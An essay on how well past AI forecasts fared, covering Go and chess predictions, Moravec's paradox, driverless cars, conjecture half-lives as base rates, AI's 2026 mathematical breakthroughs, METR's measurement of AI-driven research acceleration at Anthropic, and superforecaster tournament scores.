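After Deep Blue's victory, the board game Go became the new benchmark. The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) quotes Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, as saying "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go" and that it might take even longer. His evidence was that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months.

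The article gives better reasons too. A chess player has about 35 legal moves and a Go player about 200, so the number of possible continuations grows far faster in Go. Looking 14 moves ahead in Go would mean considering about ten thousand trillion positions, even after discarding most of the bad ones, so a computer as fast as Deep Blue would take a year and a half over each move.

Faster hardware alone could have closed that gap sooner than Hut expected. Cutting a year and a half to three minutes requires a computer about 260,000 times faster, or 18 doublings in speed. If speed doubles every 18 months, that takes 27 years, not 100. But according to the article, a longer search would have been nearly useless because nobody knew how to write a formula for judging who was ahead. Strong players could sense it from experience. Programmers concluded that a machine would need something like human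 intuition, and the reporter wrote that a computer champion would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as human intelligence.

It took 19 years for a program to beat one of the world's best Go players. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, as Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* recounts. AlphaGo learned to judge positions from examples and practice, so nobody had to write a formula for judging them. The programmers were right that search was not enough, but the only other thing the program needed was the ability to judge Go positions, and AlphaGo could do nothing except play Go.

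Hut hedged his remark and was not an AI researcher, but his estimate may have been widely shared. The reporter who quoted him called it "the prevailing wisdom" in a 2016 article, reprinted as Deccan Herald's *Recognising artifice artificial intelligence*, though that is one journalist's recollection and not a survey. There is also some evidence that specialists were still too pessimistic shortly before a program beat a top player. In January 2016, after AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said that many researchers had expected a win against a top player to take another five or ten years (Science News, *Machine triumphs in strategy game*).

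Some people did better by comparing Go with chess. *Forget chess*, a 2002 ChessBase commentary, responded to the hope that Go would teach programmers about human intuition. It said people had once hoped the same of chess, and that number-crunching was much more likely to solve Go first. The commentary was right that a program could master Go without thinking like a person, though brute force alone was not enough.

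Simon estimated that chess would take AI ten years, but it took 40, while Go took 19 years rather than the hundred Hut estimated. The estimates were off by factors of four and about five, in opposite directions, even though both concerned the same kind of goal.

### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, who expected human-level AI by about 2010 based on his estimate of the brain's speed, gave the best-known explanation for such errors. He observed in *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but nobody could give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox, though others had also noticed it.

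He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them extremely good at it. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people do it slowly and with effort. We notice that effort and call the task hard, but we don't notice how much processing it takes to pick up a cup. So the effort a person feels is a poor measure of the computation a task requires.

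This explains several of the mistakes above. Simon saw a machine prove theorems, which few people can do, and concluded that less impressive abilities would soon follow. Hofstadter thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess because people seem to use theirs to play it.

Not everything that is easy for people is hard for machines, so the paradox is not a rule. Recognizing faces and understanding speech are easy for people, and neural networks learned to do both well in the 2010s, before AI could do much original mathematics. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as sorting a short list of numbers, or hard for both, such as predicting next year's stock prices. Researchers rarely discuss these tasks, which makes the paradox look more general than it is. Nobody has drawn a random sample of tasks and measured how human and machine difficulty are related.

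A forecaster should ask how a machine would do the task, including whether it would have many examples to learn from and whether a computer could check the results. Both were true of Go, since a program can play millions of games against itself and score each one. An observer in 1997 could have known this, although few people then knew how to use it.

### Driverless cars

Driving looks like a good candidate for early automation because most adults learn it in a few months. In 2005 five driverless vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course in a US government competition, a year after every entrant had failed. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk expected Tesla to have a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

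Brin's forecast was off by only about three years if a small service counts. In 2020 Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix. Musk's forecast was off by much more. Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car to monitor it. In February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas, which is a real business but only around one in 10,000 of the trips Americans make.

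Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving AI team for five years, applied a lesson from self-driving to AI agents in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Companies had been calling 2025 the year of agents, but Karpathy thought it would take a decade before agents could do an employee's work. He recalled taking a flawless ride in one of Google's self-driving cars more than ten years earlier. The remaining work was a "march of nines", in which going from 90% reliability to 99% takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%.

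Suppose a self-driving car makes a serious mistake on one trip in ten, and each tenfold improvement takes two years. Reaching one trip in 100,000 will take eight years. An observer can learn very little about the developers' progress from a single demonstration, because a car that fails on one trip in 100 will complete it perfectly 99% of the time, while a car that is a thousand times safer will do so 99.999% of the time.

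Patel objected that a driving error can kill someone, so driverless cars need higher reliability than most office work does, and that language models already have much of the general understanding that early driverless cars lacked. Karpathy answered that mistakes in important software can also be very damaging, and that language models still had many gaps. He accepted that software can spread much faster than anything that requires building and moving physical objects.

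By Bartha's test, the comparison with cars should hold where the delay has the same cause, which is that the system must be extremely reliable before it is useful at all. It holds well for an agent that moves money or runs a hospital's computers unattended. It is much weaker for writing a program that someone can test before using, or for mathematics, where one correct proof is worth having even after a hundred failed attempts. AI's mathematical results of 2026 came much sooner than the car comparison would suggest, but they don't refute Karpathy, because his forecast was about dependable AI employees and runs until 2035.

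### Comparisons that nobody can score

In the late 1970s McCarthy estimated what AI would require. He is usually quoted as saying it would take 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of a Manhattan Project, with the Einsteins first, and between 5 and 500 years. Another version adds two Maxwells and five Faradays. He was joking about the numbers, but he seriously meant that AI needed new ideas before it could make good use of a large budget.

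Counting from 1978, his range runs from 1983 to 2478, so nearly any outcome would make him right. We could score his forecast if he had said how likely he thought different parts of the range were. For example, if he had thought 5 to 50 years was as likely as 50 to 500, his median would have been 2028. That would be a respectable forecast by the standards of 2026, but he never committed to it. His estimate of how many Einsteins AI would need is no easier to score, because nobody can say how many have worked on it so far.

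Chris Olah's scale for the difficulty of AI safety, which Hubinger used to discuss alignment, has the same weakness but is easier to improve. Its levels are trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP and impossible. Olah meant people to spread their probability over the levels and to think of safety research as handling progressively harder cases. He didn't specify what evidence should shift probability between levels, but the history of each example suggests some.

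| Level | What happened with the example | Evidence that alignment is similar |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | Engineers improved working engines for a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of them in 1824 | Failures show up early and do limited damage, and repairs keep working in new situations |
| Apollo | Hundreds of thousands of people applied mostly known physics and tested the parts before relying on them | Known methods work, but only with a huge and careful effort |
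| P versus NP | Mathematicians have proved that several whole families of methods cannot settle it | Researchers prove, or find repeatedly, that whole families of alignment methods fail |

Much of this evidence is ambiguous for now. If repairs to today's systems keep working, the problem may be at the steam engine level, or the difficult failures may appear only in more capable systems. Hubinger holds the second view and argues that the hardest parts of alignment have mostly not come up yet. Researchers could use results from current systems to distinguish the two only if they said in advance which failures they expected at the next level of capability, and then looked for them.

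AI progress also makes the scale harder to interpret. P versus NP stands for extreme difficulty because people have failed to solve it since 1971. It is one of the Millennium Prize problems, and an AI solved another of them in 88 hours. If an AI settles P versus NP next year, "as hard as P versus NP" could mean either that people would fail for half a century or that an AI would need a few days. The steam engine and Apollo don't have this problem, because people finished both without AI.

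One could define the P versus NP level on Olah's scale as the effort people had put into that problem by 2023, when he published the scale, so that its meaning stays constant. But then the scale would no longer indicate how long alignment will take, since AI can work on alignment too. Whether AI speeds up alignment as much as mathematics depends largely on how well people can check the results. A computer can verify a formal proof line by line, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a very capable system will behave well in situations it has never encountered.

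### What reviews of past predictions found

The claims above are famous, and people tend to remember predictions that were badly wrong. A few researchers have tried to look more widely.

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analyzed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, taken from a larger collection of public statements since 1950 that an AI safety organization had gathered. The predictions contradicted each other, and the most common kind put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. Every prediction of that kind made before December 2001 has now failed.

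Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked the same as those of non-experts, and others concluded that AI researchers have no special knowledge of when AI will arrive. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a mistake in setting up and reading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The mistake doesn't affect the finding that experts disagree with one another so much that most of them must be wrong.

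*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) studied five cases in depth, including the Dartmouth proposal and Dreyfus's critique. It concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that predictions of every kind should allow for more uncertainty. The cases were chosen because they were famous, so they can illustrate how predictions go wrong but not how often.

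Volunteers judged about 42% of a set of Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 to be true or mostly true. Kurzweil's own figure, for a somewhat different set, was 86%. The difference between the sets may explain some of the gap, but the gap is still a good reason to have someone other than the forecaster assess the predictions.

In 2016, Luke Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, judged the field less harshly. He read histories of AI and the predictions they cite, but did not sample predictions systematically. He found that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, that later writers had exaggerated some of the best-known predictions, and that few experts after 1973 treated human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s focused mostly on commercial programs for narrow tasks. So the common story that AI researchers have always thought success was 20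 years away seems to be wrong.

A 1972 survey supports him. The British researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Almost none expected it in under 20 years, and the rest split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. Quoting only the most optimistic third would give the impression that the field had expected success by 1992.

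Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review, note that the field still lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check its calibration. The few that have resolved are also a biased sample. Until AGI exists, a predicted date can be proven wrong only by being too early, so the record will make forecasters look too optimistic even if many prove too cautious. Predictions about chess and Go are more useful because their outcomes are known, and they include large errors, some too early and others too late.

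## Mathematics as a yardstick, before and after 2026

Chess and Go each gave forecasters a single outcome to learn from. Mathematics has hundreds of dated problems, so researchers could measure how fast people solved them and use the result as a base rate for AI, as Davidson did in 2021. In 2026 AI systems started solving famous problems themselves, and the old rate was soon about a hundred times too low for mathematics.

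### A half-life for conjectures

A conjecture is a statement proposed as true but not yet proved. In 2014, AI Impacts recorded when each conjecture it found on Wikipedia was posed and settled, and it updated the list in 2020. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal (2020) reports a half-life of 117 years for the conjectures on this list.

Open conjectures complicate the calculation. A conjecture posed 30 years ago and still open will take more than 30 years to solve, but we can't know how much more. Leaving such cases out would make conjectures look easier to solve than they are. AI Impacts used the Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It counts each open conjecture as unsolved for the years observed so far and leaves it out of the estimate for later years.

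Suppose there are five conjectures. People solved three of them after 20, 50 and 100 years, and the other two are still open after 30 and 150 years.

| Years since posed | Open and under observation until then | Solved at that point | Estimated share still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 50 | 3 | 1 | 80% × 2/3 = 53% |
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 53% × 1/2 = 27% |

The 30-year-old conjecture counts as open at year 20 and then drops out, which leaves three in the count at year 50. The estimated share still open first falls below half at year 100. Averaging only the three solved conjectures would give 57 years.

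The estimates for the real conjectures closely fit an exponential curve, as they would if the hazard rate were constant. But the method corrects only for conjectures that are still open, not for those missing from Wikipedia. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the estimated half-life too short. Other conjectures may be famous because they are unusually hard, which would make it too long. Bergal also warns that recently solved conjectures are probably easier to remember, and that few data points support the later part of the curve.

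A half-life of 117 years means a hazard rate of 0.693 / 117, or 0.59% a year. If AGI had the same hazard rate, its chance of arriving in the 16 years from 2021 to 2036 would be

1 − 2^(−16/117) ≈ 9%

This ignores the 64 years of failure before 2021. Davidson's formula includes them and, with a first-trial probability of 0.59%, or about 1/170, gives 16 / (170 + 64 + 16 − 1), or 6%. The result is lower because nobody knows whether AGI is as hard as a typical conjecture, and 64 years of failure suggest that it may be harder. The conjectures themselves provide little reason to lower it, since their hazard rate didn't clearly fall with age.

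### How well the rate described human work

Lists that mathematicians drew up in advance avoid forgotten failures. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), an August note from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives the status of several such lists. The half-lives in this table follow from the note's counts through 2025, assuming a constant hazard rate.

| List | Solved by the end of 2025 | Implied half-life |
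|---|---|---|
| David Hilbert's problems, 1900 | 12 of the 19 with a clear status | 87 years |
| Stephen Smale's problems, 1998 | 4 of 18 | 75 years |
| Millennium Prize Problems, 2000 | 1 of 7 | 112 years |
| Ben Green's problems, counted from 2019 | 13 of 101 | 35 years |

The estimates from the short lists could easily have been different. One more solved Millennium problem would have cut that half-life to about 50 years. Green's list is a working list from a few related areas, and he has revised it over the years, so it may contain more problems that were feasible to solve. Still, 117 years is the right order of magnitude for famous problems, though a little too long.

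*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) provides a larger check by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. If the 100 most-discussed problems had a half-life of 117 years, people would have solved about 18 of them in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, or 20 if another open problem replaced each solved one. They actually solved fewer than 32, with no more than four in any year. The base rate was therefore too low by a factor of at most 1.7, and it may have been too high.

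### What happened in 2026

Ord's *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* describes a series of AI proofs of minor conjectures in early 2026. In May an AI system disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude Fable then found a counterexample in three or more dimensions to the Jacobian conjecture, which is on Smale's list. In the autumn an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about fluid flow.

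The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly prime numbers are spaced, was proved in two steps. In October OpenAI published a proof of a weaker statement that mathematicians had also been unable to prove. On 20 November Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the hypothesis itself.

By early December, djbinder had counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems as resolved in the previous six months. With a half-life of 117 years, the expected number over six months would be 0.3.

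The two lists differ, so this is not an exact test of AI Impacts' figure. AI Impacts took conjectures from Wikipedia, many of them solved long ago, while djbinder ranked problems by mentions in papers. Such a ranking could favor problems already close to a solution, since progress on a problem leads to more papers about it. But the choice of list can explain only a small part of the forecast's error. Even the 35-year half-life of Green's problems implies just one solution per 100 problems in six months.

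A forecaster could have noticed quickly that the rate of solutions had changed. If the old rate still held and solutions were independent, the chance of three or more solutions in six months would be about 0.4%. But the change is harder to see in short lists of problems. In an August note, METR reported that AI had helped solve three problems on the lists it followed, one only in part, and called this weak evidence of acceleration.

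OpenAI's largest release came on 6 October, with papers on 372 open problems. It included the number of problems the model had tried, which such announcements often omit. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 major problems, for a success rate of about 9%. When OpenAI published ten results in August, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not given the number of failures.

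That figure counts partial successes. OpenAI lists 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The model fully solved about 234 problems, or 6% of those it tried. At the old half-life, people would need about ten years to solve 6% of a set of open problems. The model averaged about three hours of computing per result, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the total was between $400,000 and $4 million.

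An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a higher success rate, 45%, perhaps because the problems were easier or the model spent longer on each. Neither figure is a general success rate for AI in mathematics. To use either as a base rate, a forecaster would need to know how OpenAI chose the problems and how much computation it allowed.

### Why the old rate failed

The half-life of 117 years reflected how hard the conjectures were, but also how many people worked on them, for how long and with what abilities. If 20 mathematicians are seriously working on a typical famous conjecture, a hazard rate of 0.59% a year means that each year of one mathematician's work has about a 0.03% chance of success. At that rate, solving 32% of such conjectures in six months would take about 1,300 years of work on each one. No field could assign enough mathematicians to do that for every famous problem, but an AI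 company can run thousands of copies of a model.

More effort is only part of the explanation, since thousands of copies of a 2023 model would have solved none of these problems. The low cost of the October results also suggests that the model was good at finding proofs and didn't just make an enormous number of attempts.

The Erdős problems may show the effect of attention alone. Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the unsolved questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom wondered whether modern techniques could solve the more obscure ones (Quanta Magazine, 2026). In 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, 111 problems on the site changed from open to solved, although people had solved some of them years earlier. METR's note also found that the rate of solutions rose in 2024, but found no good explanation for the increase. One possibility is that the site's growing audience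 drew people to problems that few had tried. By September 2026 the resolved share had reached 47.2%, up from 35.5% in the first snapshot in Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era*. These dates record when the site changed, so they are a poor guide to when each problem was solved or whether AI helped.

Extending a trend would have failed too. The exponent of matrix multiplication describes how quickly the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. Mathematicians reduced the best proven value from 2.81 in 1969 to 2.38 in 1990, but six improvements after 2010 lowered it by only 0.0024 in total. In its note, METR reported no acceleration as of August. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists a method from OpenAI's October release with an exponent of 2.25, a reduction about 50 times as large as the previous six combined.

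Forecasts by mathematicians were also wrong in both directions. In an early 2026 interview with Epoch AI, Daniel Litt expected AI to settle mildly interesting conjectures within a year, which proved much too cautious. In August, Bartosz Naskręcki predicted that AI would solve about 99% of current questions by the end of 2026, but by early December it was far short of that figure even on the best-known problems.

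Replacing the old half-life with a new one would be risky. If AI solves 32% of the remaining problems every six months, the half-life is about 11 months. But the easiest problems are usually solved first, which lowers the success rate on the rest, although better models could raise it again. Tao (2026) warns that AI is using up good open problems faster than people can replace them. People can always write down more unsolved questions, such as the value of some very distant digit of pi, but few of these teach mathematicians anything.

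Applying the new rate to AGI, as Davidson did with the old one, would be even riskier. An 11-month half-life gives AGI a 95% chance of arriving within four years, but that figure is meaningful only if AI is speeding up the work toward AGI as much as it has sped up mathematics.

### Carrying the pattern over to AI research

Patel expects AI research to follow the same path as mathematics and forecasts that by 2030 AI systems will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. In this forecast, AI systems that do AI research would make this possible by achieving as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

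His main example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which researchers introduced in 2017. Others had already identified its central mechanism, attention, as a good way to pass information along a sequence. Patel reports that the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining existing ideas. A tireless system that knew all the neighboring research might have done so, just as AI systems now combine known techniques in mathematics. But Douglas knows in hindsight which ideas to combine. In 2015 a researcher would have had to find that combination among a huge number of others, most of them useless, by choosing well or by testing a great many.

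Ord's essay on mathematics argues that proving statements is only one part of the field, and not the most important. A single line of a journal page has room for more possible statements than there are particles in the observable universe, so a machine that could settle any of them in a microsecond would still never reach the unit distance problem by working through them all. People find good questions without considering most of the bad ones, and Ord sees very little evidence that AI can do this. He also knows of no good benchmark for the skill, so developers have no good way to train it. The same is true of opening new fields, such as probability theory, which people could have invented in antiquity but did not develop until the 17th century. Ord accepts that AI may learn these skills soon.

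Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without them, and that AI companies need them less than mathematicians do. The October release supports the second point. In his commentary *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the results, though he expects some once people understand the new ideas. An AI company, by contrast, could use a cheaper training method immediately.

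Patel's reply answers only part of the objection. People had already selected the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI posed, and generations of mathematicians had refined many of them. Ord compares good mathematical questions to the hypotheses that scientists choose to test. AI research has some goals as clear as those problems, such as reaching the same performance with less computation, but someone still has to choose which of many possible changes to try. An AI that chooses badly can make up for it with more attempts only if each attempt takes few resources.

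Patel may also have conceded too much in accepting that AI's progress in mathematics has leaned toward tasks such as finding counterexamples, which are often easy to check. Leech and colleagues found that only 21% of the October results were counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. AI's success in mathematics therefore extends beyond counterexamples, which slightly strengthens the case for expecting success in other fields.

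### Clear measures are not enough

In reply to Cindy Wu's doubts about measurement, Patel suggests tests such as how quickly a system learns an unfamiliar video game, and whether one trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He also cites his study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, of public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text, which they could do without expertise in other fields. An AI that is good only at machine learning might therefore be able to keep improving the data. The study covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it is weaker evidence about the later training that Wu was worried about.

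METR's August note provides a more direct test, because it follows several public contests in which a computer can measure every improvement.

| Task | What METR found by August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training a small language model quickly | Training time fell about 700-fold from 2019 to 2026; five AI contributions made up a fairly small share |
| Training an image classifier quickly | An AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, not an unusually large step |
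| Improving the chess program Stockfish | About 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no acceleration |
| Solving standard planning problems with the Gurobi software | Speed gains of 0.6% to 13% per yearly release, with no acceleration |

If clear measures were enough for fast progress, these records should have improved much faster. METR found the slow improvement puzzling because another research group had reported in January that a simple, cheap AI system beat the best known results on all five optimization problems it tried. Progress has not been slow everywhere outside mathematics. In software security, developers of the widely used program cURL disclosed 9 security flaws in 2025 and 36 in the first half of 2026, and 15 of those 36 carry an AI-related credit.

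METR offers several possible reasons for the difference. People may have spent much more on finding security flaws, or AI may be worse at optimization. AI companies may also be keeping their best methods secret. Anthropic limits how much Claude Fable 5 helps with some work on building frontier models, so people in public contests may be using weaker tools than the company's own researchers. The test may also have come too early. In August the matrix multiplication record looked just as flat, and it was broken two months later.

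### Experiments and computing power

A mathematician can prove a theorem without running experiments, but an AI researcher usually has to train a model to find out whether an idea works. Small tests can be quick, but a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. The largest training runs take months and occupy computers that other experiments need.

Suppose AI does the thinking in a research project 100 times faster but leaves the experiments as slow as before. If experiments take up half the time, the project goes only about twice as fast. If they take up a tenth, it goes about nine times as fast. Choosing experiments better could raise these limits, since a researcher who makes fewer mistakes needs fewer tests.

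Ege Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, doubts that AI can get around such limits quickly. In the discussion that Patel published in November, Erdil described a scenario in which computing power and human-made data stay roughly constant, but AI systems learn to use both so much more efficiently that ten years of progress happen in about six months. He gives this a 10% to 20% chance in the next three years because he thinks the evidence for such a long run of efficiency gains is too weak. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. He thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to become fully automated in 2027, and expects current weaknesses, such as the need for far more data than people use, to disappear fairly quickly afterward.

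Erdil has a longer timeline even though he expects that by next year AI systems will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. He and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether better software can keep speeding up research without a matching increase in computers and data. Results in mathematics provide little evidence about this, because proofs need no new data from the world and relatively little computation.

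Patel's comparison passes Bartha's test only if the causes of the success in mathematics are also present in AI research. The table lists the conditions that seem to matter most.

| Condition | Mathematics | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| A reliable test of success | Software can check a formal proof | Good for training efficiency and benchmarks; poor for abilities that nobody can measure |
| A supply of well-chosen problems | Mathematicians had already posed thousands | Partly; researchers must still choose which changes to try |
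| Cheap attempts | About three hours of computing per result in October | Yes for small experiments, no for the largest training runs |
| Results that keep their value | A proven theorem stays proven | Partly; some methods stop helping as models grow |

AI research meets these conditions best where researchers want to make an existing method more efficient and can test the change on a small model. Mathematics is a much weaker guide to an entirely new approach whose benefits appear only at large scale.

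### Measured acceleration at Anthropic

Forecasters can now use direct evidence as well as analogy, because METR has tried to measure how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for more than 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

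METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. The main evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks. The index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9.

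Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Progress could have sped up for reasons other than AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the reason. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but considered this figure very uncertain. It also thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. If the central estimates are right, so that Anthropic is progressing at twice the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times the old rate without AI. AI would then be making its progress about 1.7 times as fast.

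Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic did not pay METR, but one member of METR's team had declined a job offer from the company, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. The benchmarks are also becoming too easy for the latest models, which makes further progress harder to measure.

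Even with these problems, the assessment is better evidence about AI research than any result in mathematics. It supports Patel's claim that AI is already speeding up AI research, but so far by a factor of about two, compared with about a hundred for famous mathematical problems. The first figure refers to the growth of benchmark scores and the second to the number of problems solved, so they measure different things. Still, Anthropic's measured progress had shown no jump like the one in mathematics by October.

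Limited computing power could explain the smaller effect, but so could the weaknesses of current models. METR found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it might soon. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

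Patel quotes Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, researchers in the top tenth for AI use increased their use of internal coding agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 a day over the summer. These figures measure the companies' use of AI, but not how much faster they make discoveries.

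Patel's forecast fits the progress from GPT-3 in 2020 to GPT-6 in 2026 into one year. That means going about six times as fast as the average over those years, a speedup roughly three times METR's central estimate. If AI research is following the same path as mathematics, later measurements of the speedup at Anthropic and other companies should rise well above two within a year or so, and the public training records should start to fall faster too.

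## How forecasters who relied on base rates have done on AI

Nobody can score Patel's forecast for several years, but the outcomes of many shorter-term AI forecasts are now known. The most useful of these come from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The first superforecasters were the top 2% in the geopolitical tournaments of 2011 to 2015, where some forecasters learned to start from base rates. Superforecasters have mostly expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. Experts and people who extended trends usually underestimated progress too, though often by less.

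### The 2022 tournament

In June 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, began the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Participants first forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams. They then read another team's reasoning, and stopped updating their forecasts at the end of October. The organizers rewarded accuracy and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. On questions that will stay open for decades, they rewarded people for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say.

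Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives the median answers about AI:

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Date of "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 |
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| The same by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| The same by 2100 | 75% | 87% |

"Advanced AI" meant a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many expert fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn an old Atari game. Bostrom is a philosopher known for his work on AI risk. Only nine AI experts answered the first question and five answered the others, so their medians are much less reliable than the superforecasters'.

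The superforecasters can't have relied on a base rate alone, because the hazard rate implied by their answers about Bostrom rises over time. It is about 0.1% a year until 2030, 1.1% a year from then until 2050, and 2.3% a year afterward. In Davidson's outside view, the yearly chance falls as failures accumulate. His combined estimate for 2100 was only 20%, while the superforecasters thought AGI would probably come this century, though almost certainly not soon.

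Other wordings of the question produced very different estimates. In a survey just after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labor or an equally profound change. They gave a 3.8% chance that world output in some year before 2070 would exceed that of any earlier year by 15%. Their median for the same event by 2100 was 3%, even though that allowed 30 more years, so at least some of them were inconsistent.

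### The reasons they wrote down

In summaries of their arguments, several teams used a reference class, most often earlier predictions about AI. One team noted that the idea of AI was about 75 years old and that many optimistic predictions had failed in that time. Others cited Ray Kurzweil's mistakes. Another team compared AI with driverless cars, where the last part of the work had taken most of the effort, and with earlier machine learning methods that had advanced quickly and then stalled.

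A reference class could also support an early date for AGI. One team observed that AI researchers had often taken on tasks that seemed impossible and completed them within a decade or two. The class of failed AGI predictions is weaker evidence than this record, because AGI hasn't arrived and so no prediction can yet have turned out too late.

Many of the other reasons were inside-view arguments. Forecasters doubted that larger models would be enough, expected developers to run out of training data, or thought that a war might interrupt AI development. Some deferred to Cotra or to the forecasting site Metaculus. One team suggested that we might live in a simulation whose operators would prevent AGI.

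The summaries don't show how much weight anyone gave each argument, so we can't tell how much the final forecast relied on base rates. Hadshar quotes one team's comment on how quickly AI training would become more efficient: "Base rate thinking does not help much with this question". Another team expected progress to slow after the recent 44-fold gain in seven years, since such high rates "usually revert to the mean".

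### How the forecasts scored

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that each group had given to what happened on four AI tests:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of contest problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
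| Score reached on MMLU, exams in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better, but they too thought that all four outcomes were unlikely.

Forecasts of climate technology erred in the other direction, overestimating progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts in the field expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate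 technology. Some of the AI experts' advantage may therefore come from optimism about their own field rather than better knowledge of it.

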